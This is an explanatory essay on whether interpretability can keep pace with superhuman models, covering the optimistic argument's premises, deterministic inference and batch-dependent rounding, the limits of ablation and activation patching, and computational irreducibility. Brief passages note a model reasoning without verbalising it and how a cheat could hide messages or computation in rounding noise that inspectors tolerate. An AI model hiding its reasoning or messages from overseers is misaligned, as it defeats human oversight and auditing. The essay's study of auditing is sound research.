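# Can interpretability keep pace with superhuman models? Determinism, automated interpretability and whether evaluation is easier than generation

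## The question and the argument that interpretability can keep pace

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. The field exists because nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and its engineers cannot tell from those numbers what the model learned. They can test the model on prompts they think of and read any reasoning it writes before an answer, but that reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to how the model works. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models of solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

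A model is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best people. It may still be unable to do other tasks, as with a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can't write a letter. Whether people can still explain models that outperform them at more and more tasks is an open question. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described it as a race between interpretability and model intelligence.

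### From text to the next word

Given the text "Boulder is a city in the state of", a language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each vector is the starting value of a running total, called the residual stream, that the model keeps for that position in the text. A stack of layers then adds to these totals. In each layer, an attention step moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the total at "of" comes to include some information about Boulder. Another step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately and adds its own result to the total. After the last layer, the model turns the total at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Colorado" should get most of the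 probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token.

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusted, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, so they change with the input.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a neuron is a unit in the intermediate layer of the MLP whose output, or activation, is a single number at each position in the input. In many current models that number is *a* = SiLU(*g*·*x*) × (*u*·*x*). Here *x* is the rescaled residual stream at that position, *g* and *u* are two lists of weights that belong to the neuron, and SiLU is a smooth function that takes very negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed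 vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Because the vector is fixed, the neuron can only move the residual stream along a single line, and *a* determines how far and in which direction. One of the neurons that Tigges and colleagues describe responds to Colorado.

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents with one neuron or with a direction across many. A direction is a fixed pattern of activations, for example the first neuron high, the second low and the ninth a little above zero.

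A circuit is a set of connected neurons or features that together carry out a step of the computation. In the Boulder sentence, features for the city might activate features for the state, and those might raise the score of the word "Colorado".

Any such account relies on a decomposition, a division of the network's computation into parts that people can describe one at a time. Neurons are the obvious choice, since they are already parts of the network. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, though Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread the classic examples. The Colorado neuron also has a rare second mode, for "Tornado".

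The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. The standard reference is *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in 2022 on its Transformer Circuits Thread site. For example, a network with two neurons can store three features by giving each its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5 instead of 0. This error, called interference, does little damage as long as the features seldom occur together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles, so the overlap causes much less interference.

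If superposition is right, individual neurons are the wrong parts to look at, and researchers have to separate the features first. They built the sparse autoencoder to do this. It is a second model trained to re-express activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. It takes a vector of activations *x*, computes a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and rebuilds an approximation *x̂* from that list. In the classic version, training minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λΣ|*f*ⱼ|. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second drives most of the strengths to zero. For the word "of" in the Boulder sentence, a good sparse autoencoder might return a few dozen active features out of a hundred thousand, with "Colorado" among them.

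### Three senses of keeping pace

"Keeping pace" can mean coverage, comprehension or reliability, and a field could manage one of these while it fails at the others.

Coverage means that every part of the network gets a description. This was long the goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main agenda, Lindsey writes, was to fully understand models by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the past year the team has moved much of its effort to work that is likely to help with safety within about eighteen months. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* keeps the older goal, to "fully understand how neural networks work". Coverage can at least be measured, as the share of neurons or features that have a description or the share of the model's performance that the described parts account for, though these shares may be very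 different.

Comprehension means that a person can follow the account. Suppose a model has a million neurons and each has a correct one-line description, so coverage is complete. A person who reads one line a minute, forty hours a week, will finish in about eight years without learning how the lines fit together. The reader might not understand some lines however slowly they read, because those lines involve an alien concept, meaning one that the model uses and that no person has, whether or not people could learn it.

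Reliability means that people can trust the account when it matters, for instance when they are deciding whether to release a model. For this they need a faithful explanation, one that matches what the network does. Readers may be unable to tell it from an explanation that only sounds right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that faithfulness, which they treat as how well an explanation fits a model, is a well-defined quantity. They also want explanations in the field to be causal and falsifiable, so that an experiment on the network could show them to be wrong.

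Reliable estimates of a model's behaviour may not require anyone to understand the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the pipeline that the Alignment Research Center hopes to build. Researchers would monitor training to detect structure as it enters the model, and use that structure to improve an estimator of the model's behaviour. They would then optimise the model against the resulting estimate, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. That estimate could be correct even if no person could follow the structure behind it.

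### One run and all inputs

In all three senses, explaining one run of a model differs from explaining its behaviour across all inputs. An explanation of one run accounts for a single output, such as the model producing "Colorado" on a given text because certain neurons fired and pushed the total towards that word. An explanation across all inputs has to defend a general claim, such as that the model will not help anyone make a nerve agent, whatever the prompt. A safety decision usually needs the general claim, but much of what researchers can produce explains only one run.

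*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) distinguishes attribution graphs, which describe why a model behaved as it did on a specific example, from global circuit analysis, which would let researchers reason about the model more broadly. Olah and colleagues have come to see "interference weights" as a central issue in moving from attribution graphs to global analysis. These are, roughly, connections that exist only because superposition makes features overlap, and they play no part in the computation the network has learned. Most of them drop out in a single run, because a connection has no effect when the feature at its start is inactive. For a global analysis, researchers have to consider all the connections in the weights and work out which are part of the learned computation. Olah and colleagues studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid this problem.

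An account of one run can mislead. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An investigator who had only the first run might well conclude that the neuron was about computer security. An automated description of when the neuron activates, of the kind used in much past work, doesn't mention John.

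Running more examples helps only up to a point, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of just twenty tokens. The failures that people worry about most may also be rare. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss the failure about 99.9 per cent of the time. Winer is therefore interested in inferring how often a rare behaviour occurs from facts about the learned algorithm itself, without "so much as a single sample" of it.

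### The optimistic argument

The case that interpretability can keep pace, set out in full, has four premises.

1. The network is fully observable, and investigators can re-run it exactly.
2. Its computation divides into parts that have short descriptions, and this remains true when the model's ability exceeds that of any person.
3. AI agents can write those descriptions at scale.
4. Checking the descriptions is easier than producing the behaviour that they explain.

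The conclusion is that people, with AI systems doing most of the labour, can go on explaining models after the models have become superhuman.

Premise 1 is about the conditions for experiment. A neuroscientist records from a small fraction of the cells in a brain and never gets the same brain state twice. Someone who has a model's weights can record every activation, change one of them, run the model again and compare. The comparison is cleanest under deterministic inference, where the same input always gives bit-for-bit the same result, so any difference between the two runs comes from the investigator's change.

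Premise 2 depends mostly on the word "short". The list of a network's weights is a complete description of it, but is useless as an explanation. The premise is that a far more compact description will explain the network, and that this remains true for models beyond the human level.

Premise 3 is about labour. Automated interpretability is the use of AI systems to write and test explanations of a network's parts. An interpretability agent is an AI system that plans and runs its own experiments on a network to explain it. Tigges and colleagues already use agents to write plain-language descriptions of neurons. Human researchers could not do this work alone, if only because there are so few of them. In 2025 Eric Ho, the founder of the startup Goodfire, guessed that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers.

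The first three premises alone would leave people with a great many descriptions that AI systems had written about AI systems, and no particular reason to believe them. Premise 4 is meant to supply that reason. It appeals to the difference between evaluation, which is judging whether a given answer is good, and generation, which is producing a good answer. In the chess example, a club player cannot find the program's moves. But if someone tells the player that a certain neuron fires when the black king is exposed, the player can set up some positions with the king exposed and some with it safe, and check when the neuron fires. The hope is that most explanations of superhuman models can be checked in a similar way.

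The premises support the three senses of keeping pace to different degrees. Coverage has the most support, because premise 1 leaves no part hidden, premise 2 makes each part describable, and premise 3 provides enough workers to describe them all. Reliability depends mainly on premise 4, though premise 1 helps because a sceptic can check a result by repeating the experiment exactly. Only premise 2 supports comprehension, and people cannot always understand a short description. The premises alone also do not settle whether the explanations will be of single runs or of behaviour across all inputs.

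Ho argued much of this case in Goodfire's 2025 essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He has a stake in the argument because Goodfire sells interpretability tools. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a page about Ho by the investor Sequoia Capital, describes the company's business as techniques to understand, audit and edit neural networks. In November 2026, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership. Cammarata works at Goodfire, as do Tigges and colleagues.

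Ho emphatically defends premise 1. He writes that researchers have "complete access" to a model's weights, activations and attention patterns, and that with enough compute they can probe any layer and run as many controlled interventions as they want. Biology, he adds, has made great progress even though biologists have to rely on imperfect measurements and indirect observation.

Ho supports premise 2 with research findings. Goodfire recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a genomics model from the Arc Institute. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along helices, which lets the models add by rotating. Ho takes these results as evidence that models converge on representations more concise than the models' apparent complexity suggests. The genomics example also bears on the second half of the premise, because Ho counts many scientific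 models as narrowly superhuman and thinks people could learn new biology by studying their internals.

In his version of premise 3, language models can take over the "tedious work of parsing and categorizing model subcomponents", so the tools improve along with the models they are used to study. Goodfire was already using agents for its own research when he wrote, and he calls the results promising.

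Ho grants that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people will be able to explain in the limit. He leaves the timeline uncertain, though he believes that the tools can arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use. The essay does not mention exact re-runs, which are half of premise 1, and does not address premise 4.

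## Deterministic inference: why the same prompt can give different answers, and the fix

A chatbot asked the same question twice usually gives two different answers, which is some reason to doubt that exact re-runs are possible. Random sampling of the next word is one cause, and rounding in the arithmetic is another. If the model uses tools, the world may also have changed between runs. Sampling and tools are fairly easy to control. Rounding is harder, and a common explanation of its effects until late 2025 was mostly wrong.

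Sampling is the last step of the computation. The software makes each token's probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *z* is the token's score and *T* is the temperature setting, and then draws a token at random. But the random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, so fixing the seed reproduces the draws. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

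Tools can change a model's input between runs. An agent that searches the web on Monday and again on Friday will read different pages. Since October 2026, developers using OpenAI's Agents API have also been able to replace an agent's tools mid-session and give the model regular reminders of the current time. When the inputs differ, different outputs are not evidence that the network computes differently. An investigator can remove this variation by logging everything the tools return and feeding the log back in.

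### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of the numbers in a network in floating point, which means a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, doesn't fit. Every addition may round in this way, so the order of the additions can change the total:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

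Here 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. A standard 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant digits, so in the first line the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to 1e20. Both examples come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He also took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

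A computer that adds the same numbers in the same order rounds them the same way every time, so rounding by itself doesn't make anything random. We still need to explain why the order would change from one run to the next.

A model's forward pass, the computation that leads from the input to the scores, typically contains no atomic adds, the operation blamed in the older explanation. In an atomic add, each core of a graphics processor (GPU) adds its share to a common total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions, and with it the result, can change from run to run. A forward pass usually has enough rows of data to give each core whole rows, and where a sum has to be split, the software libraries combine the pieces in a fixed order with little loss of speed. As a check, Horace He multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, and every result was identical to the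 last bit.

Some GPU code does give different results when the same input is run again. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested many open models on NVIDIA GPUs and found true run-to-run randomness only in some models with weights compressed to integers. Cankaya traced it to atomic adds in one piece of GPU code, and the same model repeated exactly with other code. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of inference, 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs produced different tokens from the first run on the same input, and the researchers had not yet found the code responsible. Training is more prone to this randomness than inference because atomic adds are common in the backward pass, which computes how to adjust the weights.

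### How other people's prompts change an answer

Horace He attributes the variation in answers to other users' requests. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together, because a GPU working on one request at a time would sit mostly idle. Batches are larger when the server is busy, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up its sums.

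*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a request with a step that adds four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the request is alone, there are spare cores, so one computes *a* + *b* while another computes *c* + *d*, and the software adds the two results. If there are four requests, every core has enough to do, and a single core adds the request's four numbers from left to right. Suppose *a* = 1000, *b* = *c* = *d* = 4, and each result is rounded to three significant digits. The split version gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Adding from left to right gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4 after it is added.

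The server as a whole is still deterministic, in the sense that the same set of requests always produces the same outputs. But each user controls only their own prompt, so to them the output varies for no visible reason. Servers that run on CPUs have the same problem.

In a real model the discrepancies are far smaller than in the example, and the top-scoring token nearly always stays the same. Occasionally two candidates have almost equal scores, and rounding decides which is chosen. If two runs choose differently, they continue from different text and quickly diverge. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM-42* by running 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again under ordinary server load. The first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some answers matched for all 512. Once one token differed, though, most answers differed again almost immediately.

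In his main experiment, Horace He asked Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens in each answer. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, where the model began to name his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City".

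In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B on all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, at three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but the overall score stayed between 93.7 and 94.0 per cent. Someone who only wants the benchmark score could ignore these changes, but someone who wants to know why the model got a particular question wrong might run it again and find that it gets the question right. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models that reason at length before they answer are the worst affected, because a small difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows.

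### Batch-invariant operations

An operation is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same bits regardless of which other requests share the batch. To achieve this, engineers must fix the order of addition for each request, even when another order would be faster. In the forward pass of a standard language model, only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention involve such sums.

Normalisation rescales a vector to a standard size. The usual form, RMSNorm, divides each entry by the square root of the average squared entry, which requires a sum over the vector. The simplest fix is to have one core process each whole vector, whatever the batch size. Some cores are then idle when the batch is small, but small batches are quick anyway.

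For matrix multiplication, libraries divide the output into tiles and assign them to different cores. If there are fewer tiles than cores, a library may also split the sums inside each tile, a technique called split-K, or switch to hardware instructions that add in a different internal order. Both choices depend on the batch size. Horace He fixed this by compiling one configuration and using it for everything, which was about 20 per cent slower than NVIDIA's own library.

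Attention is the hardest of the three because it sums over earlier positions in the text, which servers handle in several ways. Servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed in the KV cache. Suppose the attention code works in blocks of 32 positions, with 80 positions in the cache and 48 new ones. Processing the cached and new positions separately takes three blocks plus two, while processing all 128 together takes four, so the additions are grouped differently. Writing the new positions into the cache before attention starts solves this. Long texts cause another difficulty because the server has to split the sum among several cores. The software normally chooses the number of pieces and divides the text evenly, so 1,000 positions might become four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant version uses a fixed piece size instead, so the same text becomes three pieces of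 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

With these operations in place, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical. Since the prompt and the model had not changed, this is good evidence that the order of addition caused the variation. The new operations were slower, though. In a separate test on one GPU with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention code.

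### What determinism costs in 2026

The two main open programs for serving language models, SGLang and vLLM, both adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang the same month. vLLM's version runs on recent NVIDIA GPUs and on some AMD and Intel hardware, according to the project's documentation page *batch invariance*.

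Simply switching these modes on can slow inference considerably. Gond and colleagues ran a server that produced 931 tokens a second across eleven requests. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower operations, and output fell to 415 tokens a second. Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM's mode on Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is the size of model in the Feynman experiment, and one decoding step went from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Xin and colleagues measured delays per token of 1.59 to 6.34 times normal in SGLang and 2.83 to 10.3 times normal in vLLM, though the worst cases came from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

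Several groups have since found ways to keep most of the speed. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens in the fast, variable way, then replay them in batches of a fixed shape and discard any that don't match. More than half of the requests never need a correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. Zhao and colleagues noticed that most standard GPU code gives the same result for a request anywhere in the batch, as long as the batch size stays fixed. Their system therefore processes each prompt alone and then pads every decoding step to 256 slots, which cuts the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. This suits busy servers, but with one active request and more than 64 slots to fill, it is slower than the batch-invariant mode it is meant to replace.

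*Detent* reports the smallest overhead for a fully deterministic server. Xin and colleagues point out that many fast operations are already batch-invariant, and that variation arises when the software chooses which operation to use based on the batch. Their system finds the few values that determine this choice and freezes them. On Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the delay per token is 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal one. The Chinese lab DeepSeek built batch invariance into a large model from the start, and its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes the decoding overhead as negligible. Fourteen months after the original post, speed is no longer much of an argument against determinism, at least for an operator willing to do the engineering.

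AI companies also have their own reason to make inference deterministic. In reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's answers and another computes the training updates. If the two programs round numbers differently, the model is in effect learning from answers written by a slightly different model. Xin and colleagues trained a small model with a method known to be fragile. With standard software, its average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps, and its score on a mathematics competition also fell. When generation and training matched bit for bit, the reward rose to 0.843.

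### Where the guarantee stops

"Deterministic mode" had no precise definition until *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) gave one. Inference is deterministic if, for a fixed model and configuration, any two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler get bit-identical scores at every output position that both runs reach. The scores must stay identical not only when the batch size changes, but also when the server cuts a long prompt into chunks, reuses cached work from an earlier request, or processes a word as part of the prompt in one run and generates it in another.

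Qin and colleagues tested the existing modes against this standard. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, and so did SGLang's with one of its two attention programs. On Google's Gemma3-4B, both modes failed in every category. With one attention program, vLLM's batch-invariant mode matched on 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and on none of the 90 that varied the chunks. This was partly because Gemma restricts some of its attention to a window of nearby text, and whether the software used that window depended on the lengths of all the requests in the batch. A researcher who relies on exact repetition therefore has to test the mode on the model in question rather than trust the setting's name.

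Qin and colleagues also built their own server and gave a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition, assuming the compiler and GPU behave as expected. The server passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. The proof applies only to a single GPU, and it doesn't show that the outputs are correct, since a server that returned zeros to every prompt would also be deterministic.

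It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models either. In these models a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Many of the largest open models, including DeepSeek's, work this way. In some designs each expert accepts only so many tokens per batch, so other users' tokens can crowd out yours. The answer then depends on what those users wrote. A fixed order of addition can't prevent this, because the routing itself has to be independent of the batch. Such crowding doesn't seem to be common in current open models. In Cankaya's experiments, which included Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models, the number of neighbouring prompts affected the results, but their content never did. Zhao and colleagues and Xin and colleagues both report deterministic runs of mixture-of-experts models, but Zhao and colleagues tested only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output.

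Different hardware still gives different bits. The circuits that multiply matrices add several products at once in an order fixed by the hardware, and that order varies between generations of GPU. GPUs also differ in how they approximate functions such as exponentials. Two GPUs of the same type do give identical results, as Cankaya found with A100s rented from two cloud companies. Changing the number of GPUs a model is split across normally changes the sums too, but *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* presents operations that prevent this by keeping the same order of addition within and across GPUs.

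Determinism is easier to achieve than it sounds for researchers who have the weights. Cankaya got bit-identical results from unmodified software, without a deterministic mode, by holding constant the type of GPU, the number of GPUs, the software versions, the number format and the batch size. An interpretability team that runs its own experiments controls all of these, so it needs little more than careful record-keeping to repeat runs exactly and compare them cleanly.

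### What an outside auditor can count on

An auditor who reaches a commercial model only through the company's interface controls almost none of the factors that determine whether its outputs repeat. OpenAI's developer guide, *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, promises a "best effort" to repeat the sampling when a customer supplies a seed. OpenAI also returns a code, the system fingerprint, which changes when it updates its servers. If the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match, outputs will "mostly be identical". Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, says in *reproducible output* that some variation is "not uncommon" even then, and that longer outputs repeat less well. OpenAI may also be withdrawing the seed setting. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that the company had marked the setting as deprecated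 in one interface and left it out of a newer one. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, Anthropic removed the sampling settings from Claude Opus 4.7, so customers can't set its temperature to zero.

So the ordinary interface doesn't guarantee the same answer to the same prompt. An auditor who wants that guarantee needs the company's cooperation, and usually needs someone outside the company to hold the weights.

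The least demanding check is statistical. In *DiFR* (2025), a trusted party runs its own copy of the model with the same seed and measures how far the provider's tokens stray from the ones it expects. Ordinary rounding differences produce few deviations. The method can detect almost without error, from 300 tokens of output, that a provider has secretly substituted a version with weights compressed to four bits. *IMMACULATE* (2026) likewise measures the distance from an ideal run, which it defines as one at full numerical precision. Both methods are good at catching a provider that cuts costs. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers a more determined cheat, such as a government hiding computation from treaty inspectors. As long as inspectors have to tolerate some rounding noise, a cheat can hide messages or extra work inside it.

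Cankaya proposes that the operator log the batch size (one whole number per forward pass) and the hardware and software used. The inspector can then re-run the computation and require the results to match to the last bit. The inspector doesn't need the same GPUs, because Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs, and checked it on a full pass through a model with four billion weights. *Hawkeye* (2026) also aims to let an auditor repeat GPU work on an ordinary processor. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial service designed around re-execution, where everyone uses one fixed type of hardware and a single differing bit is grounds for a dispute.

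Cryptography can let an auditor verify a model's output without the company handing over its weights, but producing the proof takes too long for routine use. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the company first commits to a set of weights and later proves, for a random sample of the model's layers, that those weights produced a given output. For Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, one inference with its proof took about 13.9 hours. The auditor could check the proof in 46 seconds on an ordinary processor. But without the weights, the auditor can't change an activation and run the model again.

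## What full access and exact repetition do and do not show

Exact re-runs let an investigator trace any difference in a model's output to the one activation they changed. Nobody can run such experiments on a human brain, because there is no way to switch off one neuron and keep everything else the same. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls this degree of access and control "simply not possible in biological systems". Ho, in his essay for Goodfire, infers that networks should be easier to understand than living things. That inference depends on what the experiments show, and they often show less than they first appear to.

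Each experiment also requires a run of the model, so testing a million neurons one at a time on a single prompt takes a million runs, and testing every pair takes about 500 billion. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects from gradients, which is much faster but sometimes inaccurate.

### Removing a part

Ablation means deleting an activation, usually by setting it to zero, and seeing how the output changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as it chose between two answers, such as Paris and Stockholm, to questions about capital cities. Zeroing twelve selected neurons cut the margin, which is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered on ten new questions. A researcher could easily have stopped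 there and concluded that these were the model's neurons for capital cities.

Yavuz then replaced each neuron's activation with the value it takes on a different capital question, and the margin hardly changed. Each neuron's activation is nearly the same whatever the question is, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of about 0.12. Later parts of the network rely on this roughly constant signal, so removing it can disrupt the answer even though there is no sign that the signal has anything to do with Paris.

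The ablation supports only the claim that, on these questions, the model's confidence depends on those activations not being zero. In normal use, the activations may never be zero.

### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run, which gives the investigator more control over what changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The investigator runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, overwritten by the saved value. The rest of the computation proceeds from there. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that layer's output carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

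The patch can only reveal what differs between the prompts. Both are in English and both ask for a place, so it will not reveal parts of the network that track the language or the fact that the answer should be a location. To find where the model represents the language, the investigator could patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead.

The direction of the copy also matters. Putting a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activation was necessary for the answer "Rome". Putting a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. If either of two parts can produce the answer alone, disrupting one of them changes nothing, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that it plays no role. If the answer needs both parts, restoring only one does not bring it back. Real models contain some of this redundancy. Heimersheim and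 Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones, and cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which the backups compensated for about 70 per cent of the loss.

Researchers at Goodfire demonstrated this kind of evidence with a riddle about *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar". When they removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. To find out how much of such a group is needed, Yavuz tried similar two-step questions on three smaller models, patching in twelve neurons' activations from the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 26 of 32 cases, the model then began its answer with the answer to the first step, as with "Simba". Patching random neurons never had this effect.

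But activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin in the typical case, so part of the effect is damage to the right answer that doesn't depend on Simba. The models also didn't need all twelve neurons. On the *Lion King* question, four were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a successful patch identifies a sufficient control handle. To call it the mechanism, a researcher would also have to show that the model needs it and that nothing else does the same job. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for several results that agree: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. A large part of Premise 1's value is that it makes all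 of these tests possible.

### When rounding decides the answer

Some outputs are poor targets for explanation. In the Feynman experiment, rounding alone decided whether the model wrote "Queens" or "New York City", so an account of the features that led to "Queens" would apply just as well to the runs that produced "New York City". An explanation should instead cover why the model gave the two continuations almost equal scores.

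Near-ties are common partly because of the number formats that models use. The popular bfloat16 format keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of one eighth. Two candidates whose exact scores differ by less than that may round to the same value. Yavuz found frequent exact ties, and re-measuring the same interventions with a different batch size and without cached results changed the measured values by as much as 0.125 to 0.5, depending on the model.

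Near-ties also make too many neurons count as causes. If "Queens" leads by 0.01, removing any neuron that contributes more than 0.01 to the lead will flip the answer, and many neurons might contribute that much. Yavuz's results are consistent with this. When the margin was below 4, 13 of 15 questions had at least two non-overlapping sets of neurons that could each flip the answer, compared with 4 of 13 at larger margins. This evidence is only suggestive, because Yavuz picked the cut-off after seeing some of the data.

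Deterministic inference can make a near-tie look like a settled preference. A server that always adds numbers in the same order might answer "Queens" a thousand times out of a thousand, even if "Queens" scored only slightly higher than the next answer. An investigator therefore has to read the scores as well as the words, and explain the margin between the top answers.

Agents add a further difficulty, because their inputs depend on what they do. Suppose an agent reads a file, searches the web and deletes a folder. An investigator can replay the episode from a log of what its tools returned. But if the investigator ablates a neuron and the agent searches for something else, the log contains no results for the new search. To continue, the investigator must restore the environment to its state at that moment. A snapshot can restore the files, but nobody can restore the web as it was then, or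 find out how a customer would have replied to a different email. The two runs may therefore be cleanly comparable only up to the first action that differs.

### Known steps and no shorter account

We can have a perfect record of every step of a computation without having an explanation of it. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function, turns any file into a string of 256 bits through rounds of simple, published operations. It gives the same result on every machine, so it satisfies premise 1 better than any language model does. Yet changing one letter of the file changes about half of the output bits, and nobody knows a useful way to predict the output without doing the calculation. Bitcoin mining depends on this, because miners who want a hash that begins with many zeros have to try inputs until they find one.

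Ablation and patching can be applied to a hash function. Zeroing a value in an early round changes about half of the output bits, and zeroing a different value changes a different set of bits. Every experiment is exactly repeatable, but even a million of them would not produce an explanation of the output that is shorter than the calculation.

A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can skip the intermediate steps. Earth's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate the planet's position far in the future without calculating every position in between. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from November 2022, argues that highly capable AI systems acting in the world will probably be irreducible, as ecosystems often are. The most efficient way to predict such a system would then be to run it in the exact environment in question, and studying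 its circuits would offer no shortcut. The post cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up, which almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted. The comparison is imperfect, because that project lacked the complete data that researchers have for a neural network. The post acknowledges this difference but argues that better data would speed up the work only moderately.

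Few safety questions require predicting everything a system does, which weakens the objection. A commenter on the post points out that nobody can predict the next move of AlphaZero, the game-playing program, without running it. But someone who knew that it searches ahead and places a high value on winning positions could predict that it will win. The post's author accepts that such coarse predictions are possible but expects them to be limited in scope. The ecologists whose definition the post borrows also observe that people can often explain an irreducible system's behaviour in hindsight. If they are right, irreducibility threatens explanations across all inputs much more than explanations of one run.

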